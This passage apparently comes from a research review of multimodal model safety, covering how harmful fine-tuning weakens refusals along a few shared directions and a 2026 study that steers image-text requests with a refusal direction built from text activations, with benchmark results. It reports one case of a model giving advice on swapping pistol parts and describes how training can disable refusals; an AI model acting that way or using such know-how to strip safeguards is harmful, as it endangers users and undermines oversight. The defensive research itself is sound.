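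The change that weakens refusals can be less spread out than the refusals themselves. Gulati and Raval found that 10 to 15 directions captured most of the change from harmful image training, and harmless speech training in Audio Flamingo 3 greatly reduced the signal along a single refusal direction. Even if picture refusals have many separate triggers, training could disable them together by changing a later step they share.

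### Adding a text-derived signal to pictures

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a signal from text refusals could make models refuse risky combinations of images and text. In a pilot test, their model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the danger was in the text but only 53.3% when it was in the image.

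Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to have missed the danger in the picture in 37% of the 200 failures reviewed. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous content but raised no safety concern. In one case, it identified a pistol and then gave advice on swapping its parts. A stronger link between recognising a danger and refusing might be enough to prevent failures like that.

To create such a link, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the average for risky image-text requests that it answered. They added the resulting direction to the activations of new requests at one layer, just before the layers where refusals form. In a second version, they refined the direction through training, with the model's weights frozen, so that it would affect harmless requests less.

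The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on VLSBench and on a second test, SIUO. In SIUO, the picture and the words are each harmless alone but dangerous together, as when a user shows a huge pile of burgers and asks for a slogan about eating them all in 24 hours.

| Model and test | Original | First direction | Refined direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VLSBench | 34.1 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
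| Qwen3-VL-8B, SIUO | 46.7 | 25.1 | 19.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, VLSBench | 69.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, SIUO | 68.9 | 11.4 | 23.4 |

On these tests, a warning can count as a safe answer, so the figures don't show exactly how far refusals rose. Another benchmark, HoliSafe, counts refusals directly. With the refined direction, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for dangerous pictures with harmless text rose from 7.5% to 35.5%, and Gemma's rose from 3.3% to 35.4%. Both models still answered nearly two-thirds of these requests. Refusals rose more when the picture and text were dangerous only in combination, from 43.3% to 80.7% for Qwen and from 17.8% to 78.4% for Gemma.

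The direction works on dangers unlike those used to find it. Xiao and colleagues used 300 VLSBench examples to build it, which could make the results on that benchmark too favourable. But when they built it from SIUO instead, Qwen's unsafe rate on VLSBench was still only 3.2%.

The signal may not come purely from text. The subtraction compared text that the model refused with image requests that it answered, so the resulting direction mixes the difference between refusing and answering with the difference between text and images. Adding it may work partly by moving image requests closer to text, as Liu, Shang and colleagues' correction did.

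The added direction also made the models more likely to refuse harmless image questions. The unrefined version cut Gemma's score on the general test MM-Vet from 62.8 to 56.0. Refinement brought the score back to 62.3, but the researchers had used the same MM-Vet questions to refine the direction. On SIUO, the share of Qwen's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, which is better evidence that the models didn't simply refuse everything.

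These results show that a text-derived signal can make models refuse pictures, but not that models normally rely on it to do so. Li and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that models rely on text-derived signals, because removing text neurons made them refuse pictures less often. To test this for the text-derived direction, researchers could remove it from a model that already refuses harmful pictures and count the remaining refusals.

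Xiao and colleagues' method also needs a model that reliably refuses harmful text, because it takes its signal from those refusals. Harmful fine-tuning on text could therefore make the method less effective at repairing refusals of harmful pictures, even if it left the model's existing refusals of pictures intact.
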